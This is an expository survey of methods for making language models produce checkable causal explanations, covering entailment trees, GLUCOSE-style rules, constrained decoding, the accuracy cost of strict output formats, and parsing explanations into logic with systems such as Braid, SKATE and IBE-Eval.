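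Half of the 12.4-point gain over the published system comes from a better implementation of the one-pass method. Writing step by step adds 4.7 points and the search adds only 1.5, about as much as the results varied between training runs. The hand check favours the search more clearly, and this check fits the verifier's purpose, which is to reject invalid steps rather than to reproduce a particular tree. The search doubled the running time to 4.4 seconds per question.

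Yang and colleagues also tested which part of the system limited its performance. Adding the reference steps to the prover's proposals raised the whole-tree score by 29.2 points. Making the verifier always accept reference steps raised it by 0.8 points, since the verifier can only choose among the steps it receives.

Search and verification matter much more when the hypothesis may be false. EntailmentBank has only true hypotheses, but RuleTaker, a set of artificial reasoning problems in simple English, also has false and undecidable ones. NLProofS classified 99.3% of them correctly, and the version without search or verifier 64.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to training the prover only on valid steps, which doesn't teach it to give low scores to proofs of false claims. A well-formed proof tree is therefore weak evidence that its hypothesis is true.

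All these results are too old to show much about the models of 2026. In October 2022, GPT-3 with seven examples in its prompt got 12.3% of whole trees right on the validation questions, compared with 37.1% for NLProofS. Checking explanations after a model writes them is still useful. In *ARCHE* (2025), a large language model writes a reasoning tree for the introduction of a scientific paper, and an automatic check sends faulty trees back for correction.

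### Entailment and causation

An arrow in an entailment tree means that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that they caused it. The standard philosophical example of this difference is a flagpole. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a pole's shadow is as long as the pole is tall, so a 10-metre pole entails a 10-metre shadow, and a 10-metre shadow entails a 10-metre pole. Only the step from pole to shadow explains its conclusion, because sawing the pole in half shortens the shadow, while shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip does not change the pole's height.

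Some steps in EntailmentBank are not causal explanations. One concludes that rhinoceroses and horses might share a common ancestor because they have similar characteristics. The ancestor would be a cause of the similarity, so the step goes from effect to cause, like the inference from the shadow to the pole. Another concludes that sodium chloride is a compound because it consists of two chemically combined elements. This step applies a definition rather than describing one event causing another.

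A tree is a causal explanation if its leaves state a cause of what the hypothesis describes and its steps lead from that cause to the effect. In one tree that EntailmentWriter produced, cheese won't melt in the fridge because a fridge keeps things cold and cold things don't melt. This tree passes the intervention test because the cheese may melt if the fridge is unplugged on a hot day. A tree that goes from evidence back to a cause, or only applies definitions, justifies a belief without explaining why the thing happened. The same hypothesis can have trees of both kinds. For example, the eruption tree explains how eruptions kill plants, while a tree that started from dead plants found after every recorded eruption would give a reason to believe that they do, but not the mechanism.

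Not every step in a causal explanation has to be causal. An example in *METGEN* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the claim that a planet's mass causes the pull of gravity on it. Since Earth is a planet, Earth's mass causes the pull of gravity on Earth. The conclusion is causal, but the step only applies a general claim to one case.

The line encoding uses the same arrow for all of these. Hong and colleagues' system sorts steps into three types: substituting one thing for another, combining facts, and applying an if-then rule. These types don't show the direction of causation either, because the rules from pole to shadow and from shadow to pole are both if-then rules. A program that needs causal explanations needs an extra label for that direction.

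Causation doesn't guarantee entailment, either. Fred missed his bus because he woke up late, but waking up late didn't entail missing it, since the bus could have been late too. Chains of GLUCOSE rules are therefore weaker as proofs than entailment trees, but each link is a causal claim.

### Chaining causal rules through a story

*COINS* (Paul and Frank, 2021) links such rules to fill gaps in stories. The system receives the first two sentences and the last sentence of a five-sentence story and writes the two missing sentences. One GPT-2 model writes rules in the GLUCOSE template about the likely effects of the latest sentence and the likely causes of the ending. A second GPT-2 model reads these rules with the unfinished story and writes the first missing sentence. The system adds this sentence to the story and repeats the process to write the second.

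In one story, Ken is driving home in the snow and hits a tree. The system sensibly linked the two events with the rule that driving on ice causes or enables him to lose control of his vehicle.

The system scored 22.8 on a version of BLEU that counts only single words. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same GLUCOSE rules, but not made to write them out along the way, scored 17.9. For 100 stories, human judges compared the system's sentences with those of an ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 and found the system's more coherent in 54.7% of comparisons and less coherent in 13.3%.

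The stories improved even though most of the rules were poor explanations. When judges looked at the rules for 50 stories, they found only 36% of the effect rules and 34% of the cause rules relevant. Part of the benefit may come from the cause rules restating the ending. When Paul and Frank hid the ending from the model that writes sentences, adding the rules raised its score from 15.1 to 21.5, but the cause rules also restored some of the hidden information.

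Chaining can also fail because two links use the same words for different amounts, a problem that better rules wouldn't solve. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) gives the chain from cold to narrowed blood vessels, higher blood pressure, a stroke and death. Each link can be true, but a chilly evening rarely kills anyone, because cold usually raises blood pressure by less than the amount that usually causes a stroke.

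### Causal chains and graphs in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems mostly prompt general models instead of fine-tuning one on trees. Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, reduce the problem of mismatched links by having models judge all the events in one news story together. Four copies of a model look for causal links, each using a different kind of evidence: the order of events, shared participants, preconditions, and unstated common knowledge. They exchange arguments for up to three rounds, and another copy compiles the final list. With GPT-4o, the average F1 score per graph was 79.2, compared with 71.5 when the model wrote the whole graph at once and 74.2 when the four copies didn't exchange arguments.

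In one of their examples, an earthquake damages a city that is short of resources, and the damage and the shortage together lead officials to ask for help. A list of links can't show that two causes act jointly. The prompt in *iTAG* (2026), for example, specifies a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the event in the row directly causes the event in the column. A forest fire that needed both lightning and a match would have the same table as a fire that either one could have started alone. Entailment trees do at least use "&" to mark premises that work jointly.

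Allein and colleagues gave nine models 276 cause-and-effect pairs from online discussions of climate change and asked for every chain that could connect each pair. The format was simple, with one noun phrase per step and fixed markers between steps and between chains. Most models did not follow it consistently, so the researchers had to revise the prompt several times and clean up the output.

The models usually labeled each link as causal when asked about it separately. They also labeled about half of the links as causal when the researchers reversed them. Some reversed links are true, since melting ice causes warming and warming melts ice. But the models' answers about reversed links also changed often when the researchers put the same question in the passive voice. By majority vote, human judges accepted every link in 27 of 36 chains from OpenAI's o1, though they agreed with each other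 only slightly more often than expected by chance.

Allein and Moens (2026), in *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, used the same pairs to compare writing a graph in one go, merging separate chains into a graph, and building one by search. Their search resembles the one in NLProofS but has no verifier. It rewards a chain for reaching the given effect within eight steps, whether or not the links are true. They checked the links against 1,560 causal pairs derived from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. For the larger of their two datasets, one model's results were:

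| Method | Links written | Links checkable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph in one go | 1,744 | 20 | 20 |
| Merged chains | 5,606 | 23 | 23 |
| Search, 20 rounds | 7,459 | 88 | 73 |

One would expect the search to be less accurate, because its reward does not depend on whether the links are true. But the check covers only about 1% of the links, and 20 or 23 correct links are too few to show that the other methods are reliable.

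The check also compares events by spelling, counting two as the same if their letters overlap by at least 75%. By the published formula, "increase in rainfall" and "decrease in rainfall" overlap by 90%, so a link about more rain could confirm a link about less rain. The search uses the same measure to merge events in its graph, with a threshold of 85%, so it would also treat these opposites as one event.

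## Training and decoding for output that a program can read

A program can check the form of an explanation, but a well-formed explanation can still be wrong. Suppose that Mira's dog barks in the night and wakes her, and a model has to report this in the template from the freezer example. It writes:

```
Mira | wakes   CAUSES   the dog | barks
```

Suppose a dog's barking woke Mira. The output "Mira wakes CAUSES the dog barks" matches the grammar (the rules for valid output), so a parser accepts it. But it swaps cause and effect, so it doesn't have the intended meaning, and it is false. "The dog barks CAUSES Mira wakes" matches the grammar, has the intended meaning and is true. If a car alarm had woken Mira instead, this second output would still match the grammar and have the intended meaning, but it would be false.

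A program can test the first property from the output alone. It needs something to compare the output with, such as the original request, to test the meaning, and it needs a record of what happened that night to test the truth. In an example from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a model was asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. It produced a valid entry that calendar software would accept, with the right person, date, time and topic, but with a length of 180 minutes.

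### Where the training explanations come from

Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce its examples, so the model's output depends heavily on who or what writes them. Crowd workers, who wrote the GLUCOSE rules, know about everyday life, but they cost money and disagree with each other.

A grammar can generate any number of training examples. In *Cross-domain Textual Explanation for Explainable AI*, Selvan used this method to explain the decisions of classifiers, programs that sort records such as patients' data into categories. The grammar builds sentences from the values in a record and from the output of tools that estimate how much each value mattered. The training examples are valid by construction, but a model trained on them can still make things up. In one of Selvan's examples, the explanation gives a blood pressure of 130 when the input was 90. An earlier GPT-2 model, trained on heart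 disease and diabetes data, had failed in new domains. Selvan added six datasets, and T5 then did better than GPT-2. Training a model is useful here only for new domains, because where a grammar already exists, it can write the explanation without inventing values.

The third source is a stronger model, which can easily write fluent explanations on almost any subject, but nobody has checked that they are true.

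### Causal Distillation

Muhebwa and Osman (2025), in *Causal Distillation*, used GPT-4 as the teacher, the model whose explanations others imitate. The students were TinyLlama, Phi-2 and Gemma, open models with fewer than three billion parameters. The data came from Climate-FEVER, a set of 1,535 claims about the climate, each with up to five sentences of evidence from Wikipedia and a label such as "supported" or "refuted". GPT-4 wrote explanations of how the evidence bears on the claims. Training then looks for the student parameters *θ* that minimize

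$$\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[D\big(M_{\text{teacher}}(X),\, M_{\text{student}}(X;\theta)\big)\big]$$

Here *X* is a claim with its evidence, *M*(*X*) is the explanation a model writes for it, and *D* measures how much the two models' explanations differ. In the experiments, *D* was the ordinary fine-tuning loss with GPT-4's text as the target. The students also received the label, so they did not have to predict whether a claim was true.

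Muhebwa and Osman scored the students by turning every sentence into a vector that represents its meaning and matching it with the most similar sentence in the other explanation, in both directions. The average similarity was 0.910 for Phi-2, 0.895 for TinyLlama and 0.860 for Gemma. They call this score Causal Explanation Coherence, but the calculation doesn't test causal relationships. A sentence that reverses cause and effect probably scores well too, because it has nearly the same words as the correct one. The published scores cover only the trained students, so they can't be used to tell how much the training helped.

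In their published example, the claim is that sea ice is declining in both the Arctic and the Antarctic. GPT-4 wrote that summer ice may disappear "during the 21st century". The student wrote "by the 21st century", which is impossible. Neither explanation includes a cause of the decline. Both justify believing the claim by showing how the evidence supports it, like the non-causal entailment trees in the previous section.

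A student can learn from such examples what an explanation looks like, which evidence to mention, and which causes usually go with which effects in that subject. The examples don't show it where the teacher is wrong, and they give it no practice in finding causes for itself. Muhebwa and Osman report that students skipped intermediate steps, sometimes reversed cause and effect (for example, rising temperatures leading to more carbon dioxide emissions), and often struggled when a case needed a causal chain unlike those in training.

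### Constrained decoding

Fine-tuning makes valid output likely, and constrained decoding makes it close to certain. The method needs a parser that can handle unfinished text. Before each token, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, the parser takes the text so far and returns every token that the grammar allows next. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and divides the rest by their sum *Z*, so that they add up to 1 again:

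$$p_C(t) = \begin{cases} p(t)/Z & \text{if } t \text{ is allowed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z = \sum_{t' \text{ allowed}} p(t')$$

Suppose a model has to say what woke Mira, in a story that doesn't make it clear. The template starts with a subject slot, and the grammar accepts only things that can be a cause:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
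| Perhaps | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| Nobody | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| Thunder | 0.16 | yes | 0.80 |
| Dogs | 0.04 | yes | 0.20 |

Here *Z* is 0.20. The same thing happens at every token, so the text is always the beginning of some valid output, and a finished text is valid. (If the model reaches its length limit first, the program gets half an explanation.)

But the model gave 80% of its probability to openings such as "Perhaps" and "Nobody knows". The template doesn't allow either, so the output will still name a cause, probably thunder, without showing the reader this uncertainty. Allowing "unknown" in the slot would fix this particular problem.

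Masking can also favour an unlikely answer because it checks only the next token. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes strings of five binary digits, and all 32 are equally likely without a mask. The grammar allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each of these should have a probability of 1/17. But the mask allows either digit at the start, so the model writes 0 half the time. The mask then allows only zeros, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

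Correcting this exactly requires summing the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is usually impractical. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for good complete outputs.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking can't make a correct answer less likely if the answer is valid and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. This is because masking divides the answer's probability by *Z* at each token, and *Z* is never more than 1.

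This is consistent with the binary example. If the correct string is 10110, its probability is 1/32 with or without the mask. The mask moves all the probability of the 15 invalid strings to 00000. Accuracy stays the same, but errors that a program would have caught now look like valid answers.

### Whether strict formats lower accuracy

The proof doesn't cover a model that has to reason inside the format. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text with JSON (a data format made of named fields) and similar formats in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. On school maths problems, Llama-3-8B scored 75.1% in free text and 48.9% when the prompt specified JSON fields. Scores on classification tasks often improved, perhaps because the format limited the possible answers. On a puzzle about the last letters of names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer field before the reason field, so it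 couldn't use the reasoning to reach its answer.

Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, a reply published by the structured-generation software company .txt, points out that a JSON-mode prompt for the letter puzzle never mentioned JSON or named the fields. With better prompts, the same Llama model scored 78% on the maths problems with structured output and 77% without. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) found the same for Llama but not for GPT-4o-mini. On a task about tracking objects as people swap them, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with an enforced JSON schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the gap grew to 27 points.

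Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found no effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two significance thresholds. Three of the 24 combinations showed an effect.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of the mask that enforces it. Six open-weight models averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the mask was added, so most of the loss came from the request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing on average. GPT-5.4-nano also did well when the prompt only asked for a format, but its maths score fell from 89% to about 30% with an enforced XML grammar. It had filled the answer field with phrases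 such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used harder maths problems and a much longer schema, with fields for the known values, the approach and each checked step. A control prompt asked for the same content in prose:

| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
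| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku lost 36 points here but none in the tests by Lee and colleagues, whose schema had only a reasoning field and an answer field. Much of Haiku's loss with the long schema came from running out of tokens, but GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with a larger token limit. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, also fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, though that is a difference of only seven answers.

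Among small models, accuracy fell most under enforcement in the calendar test. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote valid entries every time, with or without the mask, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations. This seems to contradict the proof, since a mask that removes only invalid text should leave valid entries alone. Something besides the mask probably differed, such as the prompt, or the order or spacing of fields that the grammar required.

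When Nguyen and colleagues matched the prompts and formats for eleven open models, constrained decoding did at least as well as free decoding. Gains reached 17.4 points when the grammar included facts about the answer, for instance that it had exactly eight letters.

I would put most weight on the studies that matched their prompts.

These experiments suggest that masking alone lowers accuracy only slightly, while reasoning inside a demanding format can lower a weaker model's accuracy a great deal. GLUCOSE rules and entailment trees have many parts, so they are closer to Fan's long schema than to a schema with two fields. But the experiments scored final answers, mostly to maths problems and puzzles, and nobody in this dispute has measured whether a strict format makes a model name the wrong cause.

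The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and format the result afterwards. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a separate formatting step significantly improved 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened two. In Fan's experiments, such a step recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) has the model write an unconstrained draft, then applies the mask while the model rewrites it. For a one-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of maths answers that were both valid and correct from 15.2% to 39.0%.

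*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) lets a model reason freely and then produce constrained output in a single pass. A special token switches the mask on, and the method adds 5 to 20 tokens. If the switch comes too early, it cuts the reasoning short, and maths scores fall by more than 30%. A free draft of an explanation also lets a program or a person compare it with the formatted version and notice if "perhaps thunder" has become "thunder".

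Requiring a data format may also make a model's answers less varied. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models for things such as the name of a tree, in prose and in data formats. The average unpredictability of the answers fell from 1.80 bits in prose to 1.58 bits in data formats, although only six of the 44 models changed significantly when considered individually. The study didn't test explanations, but a similar effect there would matter for events with several reasonable causes.

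### Fine-tuning or prompting

Strong models now follow a schema given in the prompt, and constrained decoding can enforce it, so the format alone is rarely a reason to fine-tune. The remaining arguments for fine-tuning concern cost, consistency and specialized subjects.

A small fine-tuned model can run on a phone or a robot without sending private data elsewhere, and it doesn't need the instructions and examples repeated in every request. But someone has to collect training examples, and retrain the model when the schema changes. Prompted models can also be sensitive to format. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues had 13 open-weight models extract names and slot values from text, and the choice of format alone moved F1 scores by 2 to 46 points.

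In a narrow domain, a fine-tuned model can perform about as well as a much stronger one. *LLM4Causal* (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 to put the results of causal analyses into words, and experts compared its output with that of a prompted GPT-4 Turbo without knowing which model had written which. The fine-tuned model's output contained invented content in 17% of cases, against 19% for GPT-4 Turbo, and fluency problems in 20%, against 36%. It left something out more often, in 10% of cases against 6%. Both models are now old, and current ones may compare differently.

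Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, tested both approaches on simulated robot boats and underwater vehicles. The input was a vehicle's state, such as its heading and nearest obstacle, with a question such as why it had turned back. GPT-3.5 wrote the 8,051 training examples. The best model, Mistral-7B, scored as follows:

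| Mistral-7B | BLEU | Accuracy of stated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Two examples in the prompt | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Fine-tuning brought the wording much closer to GPT-3.5's but did not change the accuracy. It mainly taught the model a shorter style. A single model trained on "why", "what if" and "why not" questions scored only 0.43 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, while models trained separately on each type scored 0.63 to 0.67.

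The researchers then showed explanations to 21 people from robotics companies and universities, without saying where each came from. Users preferred templates written by experts in 70% of cases and the model's text in 15%, and in most of the remaining cases they liked both. Gavriilidis and colleagues note that each scenario offered two template explanations and only one from a model, so picking at random would favor templates 67% of the time. When users chose one kind over the other, they chose templates 82% of the time. The preference is probably real, but weaker than the raw percentages make it look. The experts' templates don't need a language model, but someone has to write more of them for every new situation.

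Fine-tuning is easier to justify when the training examples contain information that the model couldn't get from a prompt. GPT-3.5's descriptions of a boat's state add little, because the state is already in the input. Records of how a model's answers changed when researchers intervened on it add more, because neither a crowd worker nor a stronger model could write them without running the experiment.

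## Parsing explanation sentences into logic

A semantic parser translates sentences into symbolic form, and how much analysis this takes depends on what the output is for. Counting how many explanations name a cause only requires finding the word CAUSES, but combining an explanation with other facts requires working out which phrases refer to the same thing and what each word means.

### Four levels of parsing

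Here is an invented template rule with four translations, each more detailed than the one above it:

```
Rule:        Someone puts a plant near a window  CAUSES  it gets light

String:      cause  = "Someone puts a plant near a window"
             effect = "it gets light"

Slots:       someone | puts | a plant | near | a window
             it | gets | light

Predicates:  person(P) ∧ plant(X) ∧ window(W) ∧ puts_near(P, X, W)
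             → gets_light(X)

Ontology:    Placing(E) ∧ agent(E, P) ∧ theme(E, X) ∧ destination_near(E, W)
             ∧ Person(P) ∧ LivingPlant(X) ∧ Window(W)
             → ExposedToLight(X)
```

At the string level, the program only splits the text in two at CAUSES. It can't apply the rule for "puts" to "Zoey places her mint by the window", because "places" and "puts" are different strings, even though they mean the same thing here.

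If the output marks where each slot ends, a program can easily separate the person, the action and the things involved. Otherwise it has to parse the sentence, and some sentences can be parsed in more than one way. In "Someone puts the plant in the pot near the window", either the plant goes into a pot that stands near the window, or a potted plant goes near the window. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gives the example "Every student saw a teacher with a telescope", which doesn't make clear who had the telescope. Slots don't solve the problem of synonyms.

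Predicates replace phrases with variables, and a repeated variable stands for the same thing. To write X on the right of the arrow, the parser has to resolve "it" to the plant. If the parser used W instead, the rule would mean that a window gets light when someone puts a plant near it. The indices in GLUCOSE make this step unnecessary, but only within one rule.

The parser also has to decide what "a" means. In this rule "a plant" means any plant, which logic writes with ∀ ("for all"), but in "Zoey buys a plant" it means one plant, which logic writes with ∃ ("there is"). People get this wrong too. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) found the mistake in the annotation guidelines for MALLS, a dataset of 28,000 sentences with logical formulas. For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", the guidelines accept a formula that means only that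 at least one turtle has a shell and can swim. They also accept ∃x (turtle(x) → …), which is true even in a world without turtles, because anything that isn't a turtle satisfies it.

When a sentence has two quantifiers, their order (the scope) matters. "Every plant is near a window" has two readings:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{plant}(x) \to \exists w\,(\text{window}(w) \wedge \text{near}(x,w))\big)$$

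$$\exists w\,\big(\text{window}(w) \wedge \forall x\,(\text{plant}(x) \to \text{near}(x,w))\big)$$

In the first, each plant has a window, perhaps in a different room, while in the second, all the plants share one window. Clark and Katz cite an audit that found more than one legitimate reading for up to 48% of the sentences in such datasets. A parser can therefore produce a defensible formula that a scoring program marks as wrong.

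The arrow is also too strong, as it was in the freezer rule. Whoever wrote the plant rule meant that a plant near a window usually gets light, but a plain arrow means that it always does.

An ontology is a catalogue of concepts and the relations between them. Linking both "puts" and "places" to the concept Placing solves the synonym problem, but the parser can now choose the wrong concept. "Plant" can mean a factory, and "gets" means different things in "gets light" and "gets into trouble". The ontology may also lack the right concept.

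Even when a translation is correct, its vocabulary can limit what a program can infer. In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) give the example "Every student passed some exam". A formula with the single predicate PassedSomeExam(x) is a correct translation, but a program cannot use that predicate to state which exam a student passed. Similarly, if the left side of the plant rule were translated as puts_plant_near_window(P), the plant would have no variable of its own, so there would be no way to write on the right side that it gets light. In their survey, they found no work that directly evaluates whether a model has chosen a good vocabulary.

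### Braid

Braid is a reasoning system from Elemental Cognition, the company that built GLUCOSE. It answers a question by building a proof and can query a language model for rules the proof needs. Kalyanpur, Breloff and Ferrucci (2020), in *Braid*, illustrate it with a story for kindergarten children. Fernando and Zoey buy mint plants at a sale, Zoey puts hers near a sunny window, and the plant looks green and healthy. The question is why Zoey places the plant near the window.

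A reader has to supply facts missing from the story, namely that plants need light, that a sunny window provides it, and that Zoey wants her plant to do well.

A semantic parser first translates the story into predicates from Hector, an ontology based on a dictionary and on FrameNet, a database that describes situations and the roles in them. The parser keeps several interpretations of each sentence, each with a confidence score. It also translates the question, as a search for the goal that motivated Zoey's action. Braid has a special rule for such questions:

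```
motivates(agent, action, goal)  if  hasGoal(agent, goal)
                                and leadsTo(action, goal)
```

It looks for things that Zoey wants. For each one, it tries to prove that the wish comes true, then checks whether the proof includes her placing the plant.

The proof search uses backward chaining. The program starts with the statement to be proved and looks for a rule with that statement on the right side. The conditions on the left side become the new goals, and the search continues until every goal matches a fact in the story. Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules, works the same way. An ordinary Prolog program fails when it has no rule for a goal, and nobody had written a rule about what Zoey wants.

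Braid fills such gaps with generated rules. A program uses simple templates to turn the goal and the story's facts into English. A model fine-tuned on GLUCOSE takes this text as input and generates causal rules with confidence scores, which the semantic parser turns back into logic. For Zoey, the model supplied the rules that she wants her plant to be healthy and that contact with light makes it healthy. Rules about what "buy", "put" and "sunny" imply came from entries people wrote for Hector.

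The question uses "place" and the story uses "put", so the program also needs a way to match them. Standard unification looks for variable values that make two formulas identical. For example, hasPossession(Zoey, ?y) and hasPossession(?x, plant) unify when ?x is Zoey and ?y is the plant. Formulas with different predicates never unify. Braid's fuzzy unification uses BERT, an early language model, to turn words into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are. It also compares the participants in the two events. In the paper's example, both events have the same agent, plant and destination, and the match scores 0.9.

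A simplified version of the proof is:

```
Zoey places the plant near the window because she wants it to be healthy
├── Zoey wants the plant to be healthy               [generated rule]
└── placing it there leads to a healthy plant
    ├── contact with light makes the plant healthy   [generated rule]
    ├── the plant is now near the window             [meaning of "put"]
    ├── the window lets in light                     [meaning of "sunny"]
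    └── "place" matches "put"                        [fuzzy unification]
```

The search usually finds more than one way to support a goal, so its result is a graph that contains many possible proofs. Braid picks the best with integer programming, a method for optimizing choices that are all yes or no. Each node *i* in the graph has a confidence *c*ᵢ and a variable *x*ᵢ, which is 1 if the proof includes the node and 0 if not. The proof must include the answer to the question. If it includes a goal, it must include exactly one reason for that goal, and if it includes a reason, it must include all the conditions of that reason. Among the choices that meet these constraints, Braid takes the one with the largest product of confidences:

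$$\max \prod_i c_i^{\,x_i} \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad \max \sum_i x_i \log c_i$$

The user can see every step of the proof and reject a bad rule or a bad match. The rejected rule or match then becomes training data for the model that produced it. The proof doesn't show why the GLUCOSE model proposed a rule.

### How errors accumulate

Braid scores a proof by multiplying the confidences of its parts. If a proof depends on an interpretation with a confidence of 0.9, a generated rule with 0.8 and a fuzzy match with 0.7, Braid scores it 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. NLProofS uses the score of the weakest step, so it would give the same proof 0.7. With Braid's method, a proof with five steps that each have a confidence of 0.9 scores about 0.59.

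Multiplying confidences also favours short proofs. If the model proposed, with a confidence of 0.6, the single rule that people put plants near windows because they want them to be healthy, Braid would rank it above a five-step proof whose confidences multiply to 0.59. The single rule leaves out light, which explains why being near a window keeps plants healthy.

Like the errors in an entailment tree, Braid's errors aren't independent. Its scores also aren't probabilities, since a similarity of 0.9 between two words doesn't imply a 90% chance that they mean the same thing.

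*SKATE* (McFate, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy of SPINDLE, a semantic parser from the same company. SPINDLE chose the right sense of a word 91% of the time. Its F1 score was 84% for finding and labelling the phrases that fill each role. Braid has to parse both the story and the generated rules, so such errors arise at both stages.

### Braid's results

Kalyanpur and colleagues tested Braid, with the GLUCOSE model as its rule generator, on 50 questions about 10 children's stories. In a result they call preliminary, Braid answered 60% correctly without training on the task, compared with 38% for the best existing systems.

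Sixty percent of 50 questions is 30 correct answers, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72% if the questions were independent. Questions about the same story are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The paper doesn't name the systems that scored 38%, and there were no reference explanations to mark the answers against. The test shows that the method can work on some stories, but not how often it would work on others.

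The larger test was the Story Cloze Test, in which a system reads a four-sentence story and chooses the better of two endings. Here Braid didn't use the GLUCOSE model to write causal rules. Kalyanpur and colleagues defined 19 types of situation, such as a plan that succeeds or a pleasant surprise, and labelled 350 stories by hand. They then trained one model to recognize the situation in a story and another to judge whether an ending fits it. These are the results on 1,871 stories:

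| System | Correct endings (%) |
|---|---|
| T5 fine-tuned to pick the ending directly | 86.15 |
| Braid, with stories as text | 87.17 |
| Braid, with stories as semantic parses | 87.76 |
| The same, starting from the GLUCOSE model | 89.88 |
| Best system in the comparison, based on BERT | 90.6 |

Semantic parsing added 0.6 points, or about 11 stories. Starting the training from the GLUCOSE model added another 2.1, so T5's learning from GLUCOSE seems to have transferred. But the explanations are shallow. In one story, a student makes the swim team and comes second at the first meet, and the explanation of the happy ending is that the story is about a plan that succeeded. This classifies the story without naming a cause, so the good score is weak evidence about proofs like the one for Zoey.

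### SKATE: a person confirms the meaning

Asking the writer what a sentence means can reduce parsing errors. In the SKATE interface, a user types a rule in English and the parser suggests meanings as they go. If the user types "The child takes the cookie from the jar", the program lists possible senses of "take". Once the user picks one, it shows a template with slots for that sense. The user can then specify the words in the slots the same way or leave them as plain text.

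A GLUCOSE-trained model also suggests whole rules and completions. Suppose a user writing about soccer types "If a player gets" and chooses the sense of arriving somewhere. The model may propose "a ball", "to the goal" and "into trouble". The program parses each completed phrase and keeps only "to the goal", because the other two use a different sense of "get".

McFate and colleagues asked domain experts to enter 340 rules from 11 children's stories and 67 sentences from four more. The experts rated how close each entry came to the intended meaning, from 0 ("not close") to 3 ("paraphrase"). About 85% of entries scored 2 or 3, and most of the problems came from concepts missing from Hector. The experts also found the tool much faster than writing logic by hand, though the paper gives no timings.

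The experts rated their own entries, and an entry that scores 2 can still contain a serious error. One rule was that a thing is visible if it isn't behind another object. The SKATE version, "If object1 does not cover object2, then someone can see object2", scored 2. Because this applies to any two objects, it implies that a cat behind a curtain is visible as long as some other object, such as a teapot, doesn't cover it. The original rule meant that *no* object covers the cat. A person had confirmed every word, but the error was in the scope of "not", which choosing word senses doesn't determine.

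SKATE represents qualifiers such as "usually" better. Most of McFate and colleagues' example entries begin with "Often", so readers can at least see that the rules have exceptions.

### IBE-Eval: IF-THEN steps in Prolog

*Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents IBE-Eval, which uses logic to choose between explanations rather than to produce them. Each question has two possible causes or effects, such as whether a balloon expanded because someone blew into it or pricked it. A language model writes an explanation for each option in IF-THEN steps. GPT-3.5 translates the steps into Prolog rules, and a solver with fuzzy matching tries to derive the conclusion.

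The paper's balloon example shows what the translation loses:

```
Explanation:  IF someone blows into a balloon,
              THEN it can cause the balloon to inflate.

Prolog:       inflated_balloon(X) :- blew_into_balloon(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if". The translation omits the words "can cause", so in the program every attempt to blow up a balloon succeeds. The prompt allowed only one variable per rule, and X stands for the person, so the balloon appears only as part of a predicate's name. The solver's final conclusion is expanded_balloon(me).

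Checking whether the solver found a proof was almost useless for choosing an answer. Used alone, this test picked the right option 51% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could write a logically complete explanation for the wrong option about as easily as for the right one, by adding whatever premises the proof needed.

IBE-Eval's other measures helped more. It also counts the steps in the proof and the new concepts in the explanation, scores how well each THEN follows from its IF, and measures how uncertain the wording is. A regression model combines these measures into one score. The full system chose correctly in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the dataset and which model wrote the explanations. GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 43% to 63% of cases when asked to judge the same explanations directly. People chose correctly in 90% or more.

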